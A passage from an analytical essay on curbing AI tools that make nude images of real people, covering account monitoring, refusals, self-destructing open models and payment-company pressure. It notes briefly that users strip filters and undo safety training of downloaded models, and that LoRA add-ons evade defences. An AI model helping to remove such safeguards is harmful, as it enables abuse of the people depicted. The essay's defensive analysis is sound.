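To deal with determined users, a company can monitor accounts over time. On Civitai, the busiest fifth of requesters posted about 56 percent of the requests for real people, so suspending them could have removed up to that share, minus whatever they posted from new accounts. Anthropic already uses quick detection of rule-breaking and threat intelligence to guard against weapons, and similar systems could count blocked attempts to undress people. But a rule based on volume would miss a man who wants one picture of his former wife, so the tool has to refuse his first request, and account monitoring can only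 supplement such refusals. Monitoring also means keeping records of private requests, so companies should limit it to requests they have blocked.

None of these safeguards works on an open model that someone has downloaded, because users can remove its filters and can often undo its safety training. Kale and colleagues suggest research on "self-destructing" models, which would lose their abilities if someone retrained them to undress people. Researchers have already built classifiers that degrade when retrained for particular tasks, but defences against small add-ons such as LoRAs are lacking. Many existing methods also require training on the material they are supposed to block, which is illegal when it shows children. For now, the best protection for an open model is what its developer does before release, although people still used the video model Wan for abuse after its developers had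 cleaned the training data.

Other companies therefore have to supply the safeguards that developers can't. Payment companies have the best record, as their pressure on Civitai to ban models of real people showed, and limits on advertising should mainly hurt new sellers. ISD criticises affiliate schemes, which pay people to promote the tools. A card company that refused to handle sales for sites with such schemes would cut off the money that pays the promoters, but it would have less effect on curious visitors who use only the free pictures.
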